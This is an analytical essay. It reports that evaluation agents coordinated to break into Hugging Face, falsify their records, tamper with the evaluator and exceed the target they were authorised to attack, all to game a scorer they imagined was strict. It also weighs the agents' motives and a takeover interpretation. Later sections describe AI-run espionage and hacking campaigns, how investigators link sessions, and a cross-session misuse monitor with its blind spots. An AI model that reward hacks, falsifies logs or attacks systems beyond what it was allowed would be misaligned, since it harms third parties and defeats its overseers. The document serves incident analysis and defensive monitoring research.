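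At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two labels, so the counts alone barely distinguish the two theories. When the analyst chose one main motive for each agent, about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records. Even this division is unclear, because an agent might want another agent's records for what they revealed about scoring. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. The sample also contains only agents that joined between about 8:00 and 9:00 UTC on 11 July, after another agent had posted a working way to read Hugging Face's files, so it helps little in explaining why a smaller number had started looking for a way in on the previous day.

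The investigators' explanation is still the better one, mainly because the agents already had the flags and had spent so long studying the scorer. The labels add little evidence for it.

### How far OpenAI agrees

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, and treats it as a case of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. But OpenAI also confirms all three lines of work in its report, which describes how agents tampered with their message logs, inserted code into the evaluator's container, and tried to substitute their own version of a target. OpenAI says the tampering was meant to convince the evaluator that the agents hadn't cheated.

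The two reports differ on how this work relates to the attack. OpenAI states that the attempt to substitute a target didn't contribute to the events that led to the break-in. That may be true of the technical steps, since the attempt gave nobody access to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues traced the agents' reasons, and some agents wanted that access because they hoped it would help them substitute a target. Both reports can be right, but OpenAI's emphasis on solutions leaves out the motive that the investigators found most often.

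Agreement between the reports isn't independent confirmation, because OpenAI drew on the investigators' work. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published their own.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives another motive, that the agents attacked Hugging Face to cover up their cheating. This is fair if it means hiding the cheating from the scorer, but there is little evidence that the agents were hiding from people. Agents that wanted to falsify their tool records openly discussed doing so in their written reasoning, which was stored in the same transcripts. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would ignore the reasoning, and the investigators aren't sure why.

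### The scorer that did not exist

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's setup didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. They had already worked out the flag two days before the break-in, and any of them could have submitted it then for full marks.

This makes their purpose hard to infer from their actions. An engineer who knows how OpenAI scores the test, but can't read the agents' reasoning, could misjudge their purpose by assuming that they also knew how it was scored. Agents that knew this and wanted a pass should have submitted their flags on 9 July and stopped. These agents kept working for days and broke into another company, so the engineer might reasonably but wrongly conclude that they wanted something else, such as Hugging Face's secrets, or control of its machines for its own sake.

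The transcripts show that the agents took the imaginary scorer seriously. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag too early, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. When one agent found a way to forge a tool's output, another asked whether this could fake a successful break-in. The first agent said it could, but advised against trying it yet. It warned that a failed attempt might poison an agent whose record was still clean, a risk that would matter only if somebody were going to check the record.

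The mistake was plausible. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and one reader of the investigation has since pointed out that ExploitGym's public code does penalise agents that first see the flag by an unintended route. The mistake was also hard to correct, because each agent had stopped running before its score came back. Some agents left programs behind to learn whether the scorer had passed them, but as far as the investigators could tell, none of the early attempts revealed this.

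The error had a common cause too. Most of these agents ran on the same model and could read the same paper, so hundreds of them could have reached the same false belief separately. They then worked together to get past the scorer, which required the board.

### What the main coordinator wanted

The agent that had taken over the founder's notes was the main coordinator of the work on the scorer. It also hoped to find clues about scoring at Hugging Face, but it had a more ambitious idea. It thought Hugging Face's machines might be involved in running the ExploitGym targets. If so, the agents could use them to replace the impossible targets with the easier versions they had built.

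The coordinator recognised that this was unlikely to work. In one assignment, it noted that Hugging Face's systems were probably separate, but asked another agent to look for shared machines or a way to reset the targets. The agents that looked found no connection, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. The investigators couldn't find out why some agents had believed there was a connection.

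If an agent drops a project as soon as it learns that the project can't produce a certain result, it probably wanted that result. But this agent's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget or finished its task. The same problem applies to the group. Activity around Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of useful results about scoring. But many agents, including the attack's leaders, had stopped running that morning, so it's unclear how much of the fall was due to the lack of results.

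Like the coordinator, 25 of the 100 agents in the sample wanted to reset their targets, but this hope would be a poor guide to the group's purpose. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, and then became a leader of the attack, had a vaguer hope that there might be hidden logs of earlier attempts at its own task. Another agent had already searched one dataset for such logs and found none. The agent that became a leader also had plenty of budget left and thought it could help others.

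Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. They expected to find something interesting and share it. "Learning how the scorer worked" therefore summarises many overlapping hopes, and perhaps few of the 700 agents had it as a definite plan.

### Why agents helped each other

One agent's pass didn't improve another's score, yet agents usually shared their discoveries freely. They preferred work that might help with their own tasks, but the investigators didn't notice any of them trying to get others to do their work while contributing nothing. The programs that reported on the scorer are the clearest case of agents helping others without benefiting themselves, because the agent that left one behind would no longer be running when the report arrived. One agent said its program would help the board but not itself. There are at least four explanations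 for this sort of help.

A reply to *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that the agents were exchanging favours. Training rewards a model for completing its own task, so an agent might help others because they might help it later, even without an explicit bargain. An agent with an impossible task had little chance of passing alone, and a general method would benefit everyone, so contributing to the common effort could be its best chance of passing. One agent did reason that helping a peer wouldn't benefit its own task, but that the collective might find a general route if someone had more time. Wijk and colleagues also found a few explicit trades, including one in which an agent offered to watch over another's replacement target if the other would do the same. But such trades were very rare, and an agent that was about to stop running couldn't have a favour returned.

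The essay itself proposes that the agents came to identify with a collective. It cites work by Douglas and colleagues, who found that a language model can identify with its weights, its current session or its whole model family, that a conversation can easily change which one it identifies with, and that this change affects what the model does. On a message board, an agent could read posts addressed to a swarm, begin to think of itself as a member, and write posts that influence the next reader in the same way. This would explain why agents accepted work that didn't help them and gave weight to the group's interests. However, only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample gave helping peers or the collective as a reason for joining the attack. The agents may also have started cooperating for some other reason and begun to talk of a collective as a result.

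The agents may have cooperated because they were trained to, without needing a bargain or a new identity. OpenAI trained the internal research model to collaborate with other agents, among other skills. In one training run that contributed to this model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. A model with this history might help any agent it meets, which fits how many agents joined an existing team without much thought about whether joining would benefit them.

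The two models' participation rates are also a hint. If GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 5% of the roughly 700 attackers, about 30% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% for the research model. The figures are rough, and the two sets of agents may have had different budgets or starting times. OpenAI also trains its other frontier models to work with an official collaboration tool, so GPT-5.6 Sol isn't a clean comparison.

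Finally, agents may have treated the board as an authority and the messages on it as instructions. Developers train language models to follow instructions that arrive as text, and the board was full of assignments. One agent wrote that it should "obey collective". Another found credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it could check what they opened because nothing on the board prohibited it. A third asked on the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it.

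But the agents could still tell the board apart from the person who had set the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Three quarters of the sampled agents joined the attack without mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. A message can influence an agent without ordering it to do anything, and a report that someone had broken in may have been enough to make them join.

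One agent's reasoning could fit any of the four explanations, which shows how hard they are to separate. The agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. A colleague urged it to keep its word, arguing that the agent was poisoned anyway and the result would save hundreds of others. The agent weighed a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, its earlier promise, fairness, and the value of the result to others. It decided to run the experiment, but the investigators aren't sure that it did.

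### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The four explanations do predict different patterns across many transcripts.

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Exchange of favours | Agents help those that have helped them or could do so later, and help less as their own run nears its end |
| Identification with a collective | Agents start to describe themselves as members after reading the board, and then accept greater costs than similar agents that don't |
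| Trained cooperativeness | Agents help from their first contact, however the board describes the group, and models with different training help at different rates |
| Messages taken as instructions | Agents act on an assignment more often than on the same information posted as news |

Some of these tests are possible with existing data. To classify the board's traffic, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read in each stretch of its transcript. This produced a database of about 110,000 messages, many matched to both writer and reader. The count is too high, probably because it includes duplicates and posts that agents tried but failed to make. A researcher could still use the database to check whether agents favoured those that had helped them, or whether they responded differently to assignments and news. The essay on swarm identity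 suggests similar checks, including whether the agents' language became more collectivist over time and whether agents that used such language deferred more to the group. Wijk and colleagues don't report any of these comparisons.

The effect of training is harder to isolate, because training could make an agent more inclined to trade favours, identify with a group or obey a message. The best test would be to rerun the same model with different messages on the board. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. Such experiments can be informative. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym can drop more than a hundredfold when it runs with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers use.

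### What AI analysts can get wrong about purpose

Most of this account of the agents' motives comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts for the investigators. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' judgement that the analyst agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". A mistake about a motive is harder to catch than a counting error because there are no totals to check it against, and the wrong motive can still sound convincing.

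GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of adopting its subject's viewpoint matters most when it has to judge motives. One analyst's account of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code left the deception unclear, and the investigators then asked a second analyst to review the behaviour. The second analyst suggested that the first might have made the change sound too worrying, because the agent had the board's approval and may have thought it had the owner's. This treated approval from other attackers as an excuse. An analyst with this habit could easily report "wanted to understand the scorer" where a human reader would write "wanted to cheat".

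The investigators' search method could also bias the findings. They had the analysts scan all the transcripts for particular behaviours, such as helping peers, and rate the examples by how important or interesting they were. This is a good way to find striking cases of generosity, but it doesn't show how often agents refused to help. The investigators worry that the analysts' selections may exaggerate how coordinated the agents were. They also merged two of the three lines of work in their charts because the classifier couldn't reliably tell tampering with records from tampering with the scorer.

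The human investigators also lacked context. Until their last visit, they thought the name of the main coordinating agent referred to a phase of one of the group's projects. Outside readers have even less context, because OpenAI limited the published report to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. Many of the other passages are therefore paraphrases, some with parts marked as uncertain.

The reconstructed times matter less here than in the chronology. A transcript shows the order of an agent's actions even without timestamps, so it can show that an agent read a message before changing its plans. Tracing how an idea passed between agents does require the reconstructed times, some of which may be wrong by hours.

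Other gaps come from the scope that OpenAI and the investigators agreed, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Much of the evidence about trained cooperativeness would come from studying the training. The investigators also didn't look carefully at what agents finally submitted when their budgets ran out. Those submissions would be a useful check on the whole account, because an agent that had the right flag but believed the scorer was strict had to choose between submitting the flag and giving up the pass.

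### Cotra's reading and the replies

Cotra has published a more alarming personal interpretation. She feels that the attack is more than halfway from the typical public cases of six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or opened answer files, to a full AI takeover. She cites the number of agents, their willingness to make sacrifices for each other, the ambition of their projects and their efforts to falsify records. She later clarified that she expects agents to be capable, within about six months, of keeping a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. A takeover could follow as the company handed more of its work to AI systems.

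One reader asked how a takeover would happen, and doubted that most of the possible routes would be available within six months. Another questioned whether "rogue agency" was the right description, suggesting that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped.

The second reply fits the evidence about motive well. Nearly all the sampled agents connected the attack to the scorer, and the main coordinator seems to have lost interest when the attack couldn't help with the targets. Cotra acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. But her concern applies even if they only wanted to pass. The tools they built to fool an imaginary scorer also put false entries into the transcripts that human investigators later read, and two thirds of the sampled agents wanted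 infrastructure or credentials for general use.

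## Hacking campaigns run through many AI sessions: how the sessions were tied together

Nobody told the agents in OpenAI's test to attack Hugging Face, but in most hacking campaigns somebody chooses the targets, so the sessions have a shared purpose from the start. An observer may still struggle to work out that purpose, because whoever directs the campaign also decides what information each session receives.

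Two campaigns show how investigators tied sessions together using different evidence. In the first, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had records of the sessions but not the attackers' machines. In the second, TrendAI, the business-security arm of Trend Micro, analysed the attackers' server but couldn't identify the models behind it.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

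Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The operation targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

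The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, together with common security-testing tools. A person entered a target, and a framework built by the group set Claude to work on several targets in parallel. The sessions received the attack as small technical tasks, such as looking for weaknesses or checking whether a credential worked, and each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also falsely told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The lie was plausible because real security firms make many of the same requests. They do so with the client's consent, but a transcript may contain only the operator's word that the client agreed.

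Anthropic says little about how it first noticed the campaign, only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. In a shorter announcement, it calls the first finding "suspicious activity" that it understood later. So Anthropic probably noticed persistent odd behaviour before it recognised a campaign. Mapping the operation took another ten days, during which Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. This suggests it found them gradually, by working outwards from the first ones.

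Anthropic doesn't explain how it linked the accounts, but its description of the campaign indicates what evidence it could have used. Claude kept structured files on the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. These files let operators resume work after an interruption and hand it to each other. If a session on one account loaded notes written by a session on another, Anthropic could have found the same text in both transcripts, which a shared model or a similar task wouldn't explain.

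The description also doesn't make clear where the overall plan was kept. In one passage, Claude splits the attack into tasks for other Claude sessions. In the next, the group's software tracks the state of the attack and combines the results. Anthropic had at least one transcript containing the parts together if Claude did the splitting, but had to reconstruct the plan from the parts if the software did it.

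### How much of the work people did

Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort and that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. It bases these estimates on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at their peak arrived several times a second. That speed is good evidence of automation because no person works that fast, but it doesn't measure how the effort was divided between people and Claude.

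Two worked examples in the report allow a rough check. In one, Claude works for one to four hours and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person spends five to twenty minutes. People therefore account for about 1% to 14% of the time. The higher estimate might include the time people spent building the framework, which the examples leave out, but Anthropic doesn't show its calculation.

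People stepped in to approve the move from surveying a target to attacking it, authorise the use of stolen credentials and decide which data to take. These few decisions are probably better evidence of what the group wanted from the campaign than thousands of requests to scan a system.

### What outsiders can check

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing little evidence that others could check. The report contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other companies could look for in their own logs. It doesn't name the victims, give the number of accounts or explain why Anthropic attributed the campaign to a state. Readers therefore can't check whether the roughly thirty targets belonged to one campaign or whether Anthropic had grouped together several customers who used similar prompts.

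Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some people outside the company could check parts of the report. It may also have had good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting victims and not teaching attackers how it detects them. But it could have said in general terms whether it linked accounts through shared files, payment details or something else.

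The criticism matters most for the attribution to China, which needs outside evidence because people rarely say in a prompt who employs them. Anthropic is better placed to know that Claude received these requests and that software was sending them. But the transcripts are an unreliable record of what happened to the victims, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

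### Nineteen reports on one server

Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (roughly, "Not only ARTEX", 2026) covers three sets of servers that attackers used against organisations in Japan. The servers held tools, target lists, results and command histories. On the first set, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program for testing a network's defences.

Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) reports that attackers divided the work among 44 AI agents, which handled everything from surveying targets to stealing data and writing reports. During a short period in October 2026, the agents checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI confirmed serious break-ins at only some of these organisations and found no evidence of success at many others.

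According to NDTV, each organisation had its own evidence log and a report in the same format. TrendAI took this as a sign of a structured, automated process rather than one hacker's scattered notes. The shared format suggests that one procedure produced all the reports, and the separate logs suggest that it ran afresh for each target, but neither shows who was running it. The main evidence for a common operator is that all the reports were on the same attack platform.

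If TrendAI had found the same 19 reports on 19 unrelated machines, the format would have been much weaker evidence. CyberStrikeAI's agents write reports as part of their job, so the layout may be the program's default. The machines' owners might have had no connection beyond downloading the same program.

News coverage makes it easy to confuse a hacking tool with the people using it. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) names the tool as the attacker in its headline, and NDTV calls the whole operation by the tool's name. But other people use CyberStrikeAI too. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) covers a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which the security company Kaspersky found the same tool. Those operators also appeared to speak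 Chinese. The two campaigns share a tool and probably a language, but that is not enough to treat them as one campaign.

TrendAI didn't conclude that the three sets of servers in its investigation had a common operator, even though all three contained simplified Chinese and were used mainly against Japan. The use of AI also differed greatly among them. On the second, a person used a language model to plan attacks and build tools. For the third, TrendAI had no direct evidence that AI had helped write the scripts, but inferred it from their style.

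### Why some shared features are stronger than others

A shared feature is good evidence of a common operator if unrelated operators would rarely share it. The usual way to express this is a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{same operator})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{different operators})}.$$

Similar requests have a low ratio because thousands of people ask an AI model to look for the same well-known weaknesses. Formats, infrastructure and target lists usually have higher ratios, but each can mislead an investigator in a different way.

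| Shared feature | Why unrelated operators seldom share it | When they might |
|---|---|---|
| Report format | Headings, file names and layout are largely arbitrary | They use the same program or template |
| Server or control program | Using it requires access | Somebody rents it out, sells it or breaks into it |
| Target list | There are many possible targets | They start from the same list of vulnerable systems |

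Suppose two unrelated operators each pick 20 targets at random from 10,000 companies. The chance that they share three or more targets is less than one in 100,000. But if both instead picked theirs at random from the same public list of 40 companies running outdated software, they would share ten on average. An investigator therefore needs to know how the operators could have found their targets before treating an overlap as evidence that the operators are linked.

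Unrelated operators are more likely to match on many features at once if they use the same public tool. ARTEX, an agent framework developed in China, is an example. Its developer released it as open source in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after reports of misuse, according to Mynavi News' *日本企業へのサイバー攻撃に中国発AIツール「ARTEX」悪用、標的は約20社* (2026). By then it had spread. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* reports that the FBI counted more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet in early November, and that extortionists and suspected Chinese groups had both used the tool.

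Suppose one operator runs seven of 1,600 such consoles, and an investigator has found one of them. Another console picked at random has a 6 in 1,599 chance of belonging to the same operator, or about 0.4%. Finding that it runs ARTEX doesn't change that chance, because all 1,600 do. If the two consoles share a customised report heading that the operator always uses and that only one in 1,000 unrelated consoles would have, the chance of a common operator rises to about 79%. A second, equally rare match would raise it above 99.9%, but only if the two matches are independent. If both customisations came with the same modified copy of ARTEX, they should count as one match.

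Public tools and prompts are part of the shared context $C$ introduced earlier. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) describes an attacker with little security knowledge who gave Claude Code 819 "skills", or reusable instructions, from public repositories. Anyone else who downloaded them could generate similar sessions without having heard of this attacker.

### Linking servers to each other

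In *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), the Japanese security company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae tried to go further and link several servers. GMO had suspected from victims' logs that AI was behind a series of break-ins, and then found ARTEX on infrastructure that the attackers had used. They had targeted about 20 Japanese companies from this infrastructure, nine of which had the same type of website. CrowdStrike, another security company, had already reported an ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial firms. GMO inferred that the attackers were running campaigns by country and industry, with a separate server for each.

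GMO used this idea to search for more servers and found six that mainly targeted Japanese companies. Each targeted a different mix of industries. One concentrated on insurance and finance, for example, and another on online shops, media and logistics. GMO concluded that one group was responsible for several of the breaches. Eight of the companies it identified as targets had disclosed data leaks in September or October.

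The pattern could be a division of labour within one group, but several groups with different interests could also produce it. The focus on Japan is weak evidence for a single group, because GMO had looked for servers with that focus. GMO also didn't confirm that ARTEX was on all six servers. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that investigators led by Japan's computer emergency centre found about 1,000 suspect servers online since October, most of them hosting tools such as ARTEX, so there were many other candidates. The targets alone don't show whether one group was responsible, though GMO may have had better evidence that it didn't publish.

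A shared control program ties sessions together much more firmly. CrowdStrike found that a Chinese-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, chip makers and telecoms companies in at least 14 countries, so sorting the attacks by country or industry would have made one campaign look like several. The agents also stored what they learned in a shared graph, so they could rely on each other's findings.

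Sometimes a victim can see part of this dependence. In one ARTEX intrusion described by @IT, errors among 240 logged events suggested that several agents were working on the same job and overwriting each other's changes. These errors are better evidence of joint work than speed, which shows only that software was acting, but they don't identify the person in charge.

Investigators also need a way to tell when two campaigns are separate. Trend Micro at first thought two AI-assisted campaigns with overlapping features might be related. It later found that one group of operators probably spoke Portuguese and the other Spanish, so it tracked them separately. But a single group can include speakers of both languages, and Trend Micro acknowledges that the relationship remains unknown.

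### What each observer could establish about purpose

The GTG-1002 operators had described their work as defensive testing, but Anthropic could see the sessions go on to extract data and sort it by its value as intelligence. Anthropic also found evidence that the operators passed their access to other teams. These findings are strong evidence against the cover story but weaker evidence of espionage for a state, because a criminal group that sold stolen data might also sort it by value and sell its access. The conclusion that the campaign was state espionage depends largely on Anthropic's attribution, and Anthropic didn't publish the basis for it.

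TrendAI, by contrast, had to infer the operators' intentions from their tools and results. The CyberStrikeAI platform could produce fake login pages in Japanese and carry an attack through to data theft, which makes a legitimate security test unlikely. The target list shows where the operators were looking and the reports show what they tried, but neither shows what they meant to do with the data. The same platform could serve a spy, an extortionist or someone who sells both of them access to hacked systems.

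A provider also sees less of a campaign when attackers use several models. Vapor Panda's framework ran mostly on DeepSeek's models but sent some of the work to a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. Each provider would have received only some of the requests, and perhaps none that showed the full plan. Anthropic notes that it, too, can see only how people use Claude.

An outside investigator can occasionally see more than any provider. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which Vapor Panda's operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. It also described the agent frameworks of four other attackers, which it could do because those attackers had left the files in publicly accessible folders. These discoveries depended on what the attackers exposed, so the campaigns that outsiders understand best may be the work of unusually careless operators.

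## A monitor that compares sessions from different accounts

A provider of AI models can find a campaign by comparing sessions on its own service while they are running, without waiting for a victim or an outside investigator to discover it. A *cross-session monitor* judges several sessions together, often from different accounts. It is meant to catch misuse that is visible only across sessions, which a monitor that reads one session at a time misses.

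In May 2026, researchers tested a cross-session monitor for cyberattacks. One part, which uses little compute, scores every request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from any account. The other part, a language model, reads a group's evidence only once enough has accumulated.

### From a request to a cluster

The monitor first scores how suspicious each request looks by itself, as an ordinary monitor would. It then turns the request's text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model that produces embeddings is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. "I can't log in" and "How do I reset a forgotten password?" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be close.

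The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine of two lists of numbers equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers rather than two.

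A *cluster* is a group of requests with similar embeddings, and its centre is the average of those embeddings. The monitor compares each new embedding with the existing centres. If a centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster. Requests from one job can be split across neighbouring clusters, so the final version of the monitor can assign a request to several related clusters.

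For each cluster, the monitor removes duplicates, ranks the entries by suspicion and keeps the top ones as evidence. An earlier version kept ambiguous entries in memory too long, which caused many false alarms.

When the evidence from a request or its cluster passes a threshold, the monitor calls the language model to act as a judge. The judge receives a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious entries, each with a score, a session identifier and a shortened text. Its instructions are to work out first whether the evidence comes from one session or several, to give more weight to offensive steps that recur across sessions, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or a security competition. The judge then returns a score and a decision to allow or deny the request.

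### How weak signals add up

Suppose four accounts ask about different parts of one company's login system, and their requests score 0.45, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.35. A monitor that reads each request separately and refuses anything above 0.8 would let all four through. But suppose the requests fall into one cluster, and the monitor calls the judge when a cluster's scores add up to more than 1.5. The first three requests bring the total to 1.25, and the fourth brings it to 1.60, so the monitor calls the judge.

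A total that passes the threshold justifies only a closer look. It doesn't show that the four accounts are working together. They could belong to attackers, the company's own security staff, or four students set the same exercise. The judge can still allow the request.

The example also shows why the monitor shouldn't add up every score. A thousand harmless requests that score 0.01 each would total 10, so any popular topic would eventually trigger a call to the judge. If the monitor counted only the four highest scores, the total would be 0.04.

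This helps less when a cluster contains many requests, because some harmless ones will look suspicious by chance. If one harmless request in a hundred scores 0.4 or more, a cluster of a thousand will contain about ten of them, and the top four will add up to at least 1.6. Raising the threshold would prevent this false alarm, but the monitor would then miss the four accounts in the example.

### Why the monitor compares requests with cluster centres

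Comparing each new request with every past session would soon take too much computation. With a million past sessions, each request would need a million comparisons. If those sessions form 2,000 clusters, each request needs only 2,000 comparisons, one with the centre of each cluster.

Updating a centre is cheap too. If a cluster has $n$ members and centre $c$, adding a request with embedding $x$ gives a new centre

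$$c' = \frac{nc + x}{n+1},$$

so the program doesn't need to reopen the old sessions. Rebuilding the clusters by comparing all 2,000 centres with each other would take almost 2 million comparisons. In the researchers' tests, the cost of placing a request grew in proportion to the number of clusters, not its square, and so did the memory that the monitor needed.

The judge is the expensive part, but most requests never reach it. The researchers report negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic. Providers already save money in a similar way when they check single conversations. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's production system starts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity, and has a more expensive second stage. In the cross-session monitor, requests from other accounts can also trigger the expensive stage.

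### What the monitor caught

The researchers mixed simulated attacks with harmless traffic and compared their monitor with an ordinary one that judged each session separately. They counted an attack campaign as caught if the monitor flagged it at any point, but counted false positives per conversation.

| Harmless conversations for each attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged per million harmless conversations |
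|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-session | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 23,500–30,900 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% | 27,200 |
| 100 | Cross-session | 65.8% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Cross-session, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% | 43,000 |
| 100 | Ordinary, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% | 90,100 |

The ordinary monitor did fairly well, considering that it couldn't compare sessions, so many of the simulated campaigns must have included at least one request that looked suspicious by itself. Comparing sessions helped with the remaining campaigns, and also reduced false alarms for the same number of campaigns caught. With a hundred times more harmless traffic, the ordinary monitor had to flag more than twice as many harmless conversations as the monitor that compared sessions to catch 85% of the campaigns.

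The cross-session monitor also flagged campaigns earlier. With the larger amount of harmless traffic, its more sensitive version let through 25.4 harmful steps before a flag, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. This measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner.

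False positives would still be a serious problem for a large service. Suppose a million harmless conversations pass through it alongside 100 campaigns, and the rates from the fourth and third rows of the table hold. The ordinary monitor would catch 55 campaigns and the cross-session monitor about 66, but each would wrongly flag 14,700 conversations. That is more than 200 false alarms for every campaign the cross-session monitor catches.

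These errors probably wouldn't be spread evenly among users. According to the judge's instructions, its policy may block legitimate defensive security work. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in real traffic, where Anthropic's safety classifiers at the time wrongly flagged groups of programming questions related to security, as well as job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A security tester might therefore run into false alarms every day, while most other users never did.

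### Why real traffic could be harder

The monitor performed worse when the test mix contained a higher proportion of harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each attack conversation, it caught 87.2% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 3.09%. With a hundred, it caught 85.0% at a false-positive rate of 4.30%. A real service could have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each attack conversation.

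The researchers also report that the monitor's advantage over the ordinary one narrows when there is a very large amount of harmless traffic. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the settings for the two mixes have different false-positive rates. The effect is plausible, though, because clusters help by bringing scattered evidence together, and they help less when each contains so much harmless traffic that some of it also looks suspicious.

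Simulated traffic may also contain too few harmless groups. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studies a different monitor using real chat records and points out that ordinary users often act alike. A homework deadline can bring hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's software can send similar prompts from several accounts. These are common causes in the sense used earlier. A simulation that draws its harmless sessions independently would leave them out and make the monitor look better than it is.

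Shared causes also make it harder to measure false positives. Khilar recorded no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic, which would normally suggest a false-positive rate below about 0.3%. But the samples came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week share the same events. If each week counts as only one independent observation, the upper bound rises to about 12%. A provider that measured false positives over a million conversations from one quiet week could be overconfident for the same reason.

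The cross-session tests are also limited because they used models such as GPT-5.2, which is older than the GPT-5.6 Sol agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face. A more capable model might finish a task in fewer requests, leaving the monitor with less to accumulate. It might also ask for things differently, so scores and thresholds tuned on older models might not work for it.

The researchers tested the monitor against people as well as simulated attacks. Over two months, six testers made more than 100,000 attack attempts under 1,159 user names. The monitor also helped against ordinary *jailbreaks*, attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules, because people reused versions of the same attempt in different sessions. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single long conversation, the flagging rate rose at first and then levelled off.

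This is useful, but it makes an alarm harder to interpret. One person trying a jailbreak ten times and a task split across ten sessions can both fill a cluster. The difference is whether any session depends on another, which a total of suspicion scores doesn't measure.

### Similar topics and shared purposes

Embeddings group requests by topic, which doesn't always match their purpose. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of someone working on a robotics project who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions have one purpose, but an ordinary embedding model might put them in three clusters. It could also group three unrelated people who ask about batteries for different reasons.

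Liao and colleagues tried to solve this by training an embedding model on purposes instead of topics. They trained it to place questions from the same task close together and questions from different tasks further apart. On reworded questions that the model hadn't seen, it placed 64.9% of the related questions among its ten closest matches, up from 53.0% before this training. A model more than 25 times its size scored 58.8%.

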